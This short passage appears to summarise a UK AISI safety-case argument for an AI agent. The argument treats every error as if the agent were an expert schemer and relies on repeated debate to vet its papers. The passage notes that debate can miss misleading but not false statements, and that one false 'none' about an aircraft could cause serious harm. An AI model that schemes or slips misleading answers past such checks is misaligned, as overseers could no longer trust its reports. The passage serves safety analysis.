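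UK AISI assumes the worst about each error, as if the agent were an expert schemer, so it limits the argument to settings where a few bad actions cannot do much damage. The company also debates each finished paper several times and uses it only if it passes every time. The debates might still miss statements that are misleading but not false.

UK AISI concludes that nobody can yet make a strong argument for safety along these lines, although it expects better techniques to help. The third and fourth claims also fail in settings where a single error can cause serious harm. If the engineer's archive concerns an aircraft due to fly tomorrow, one false "none" could cause such harm before the system can be trained on its mistake.
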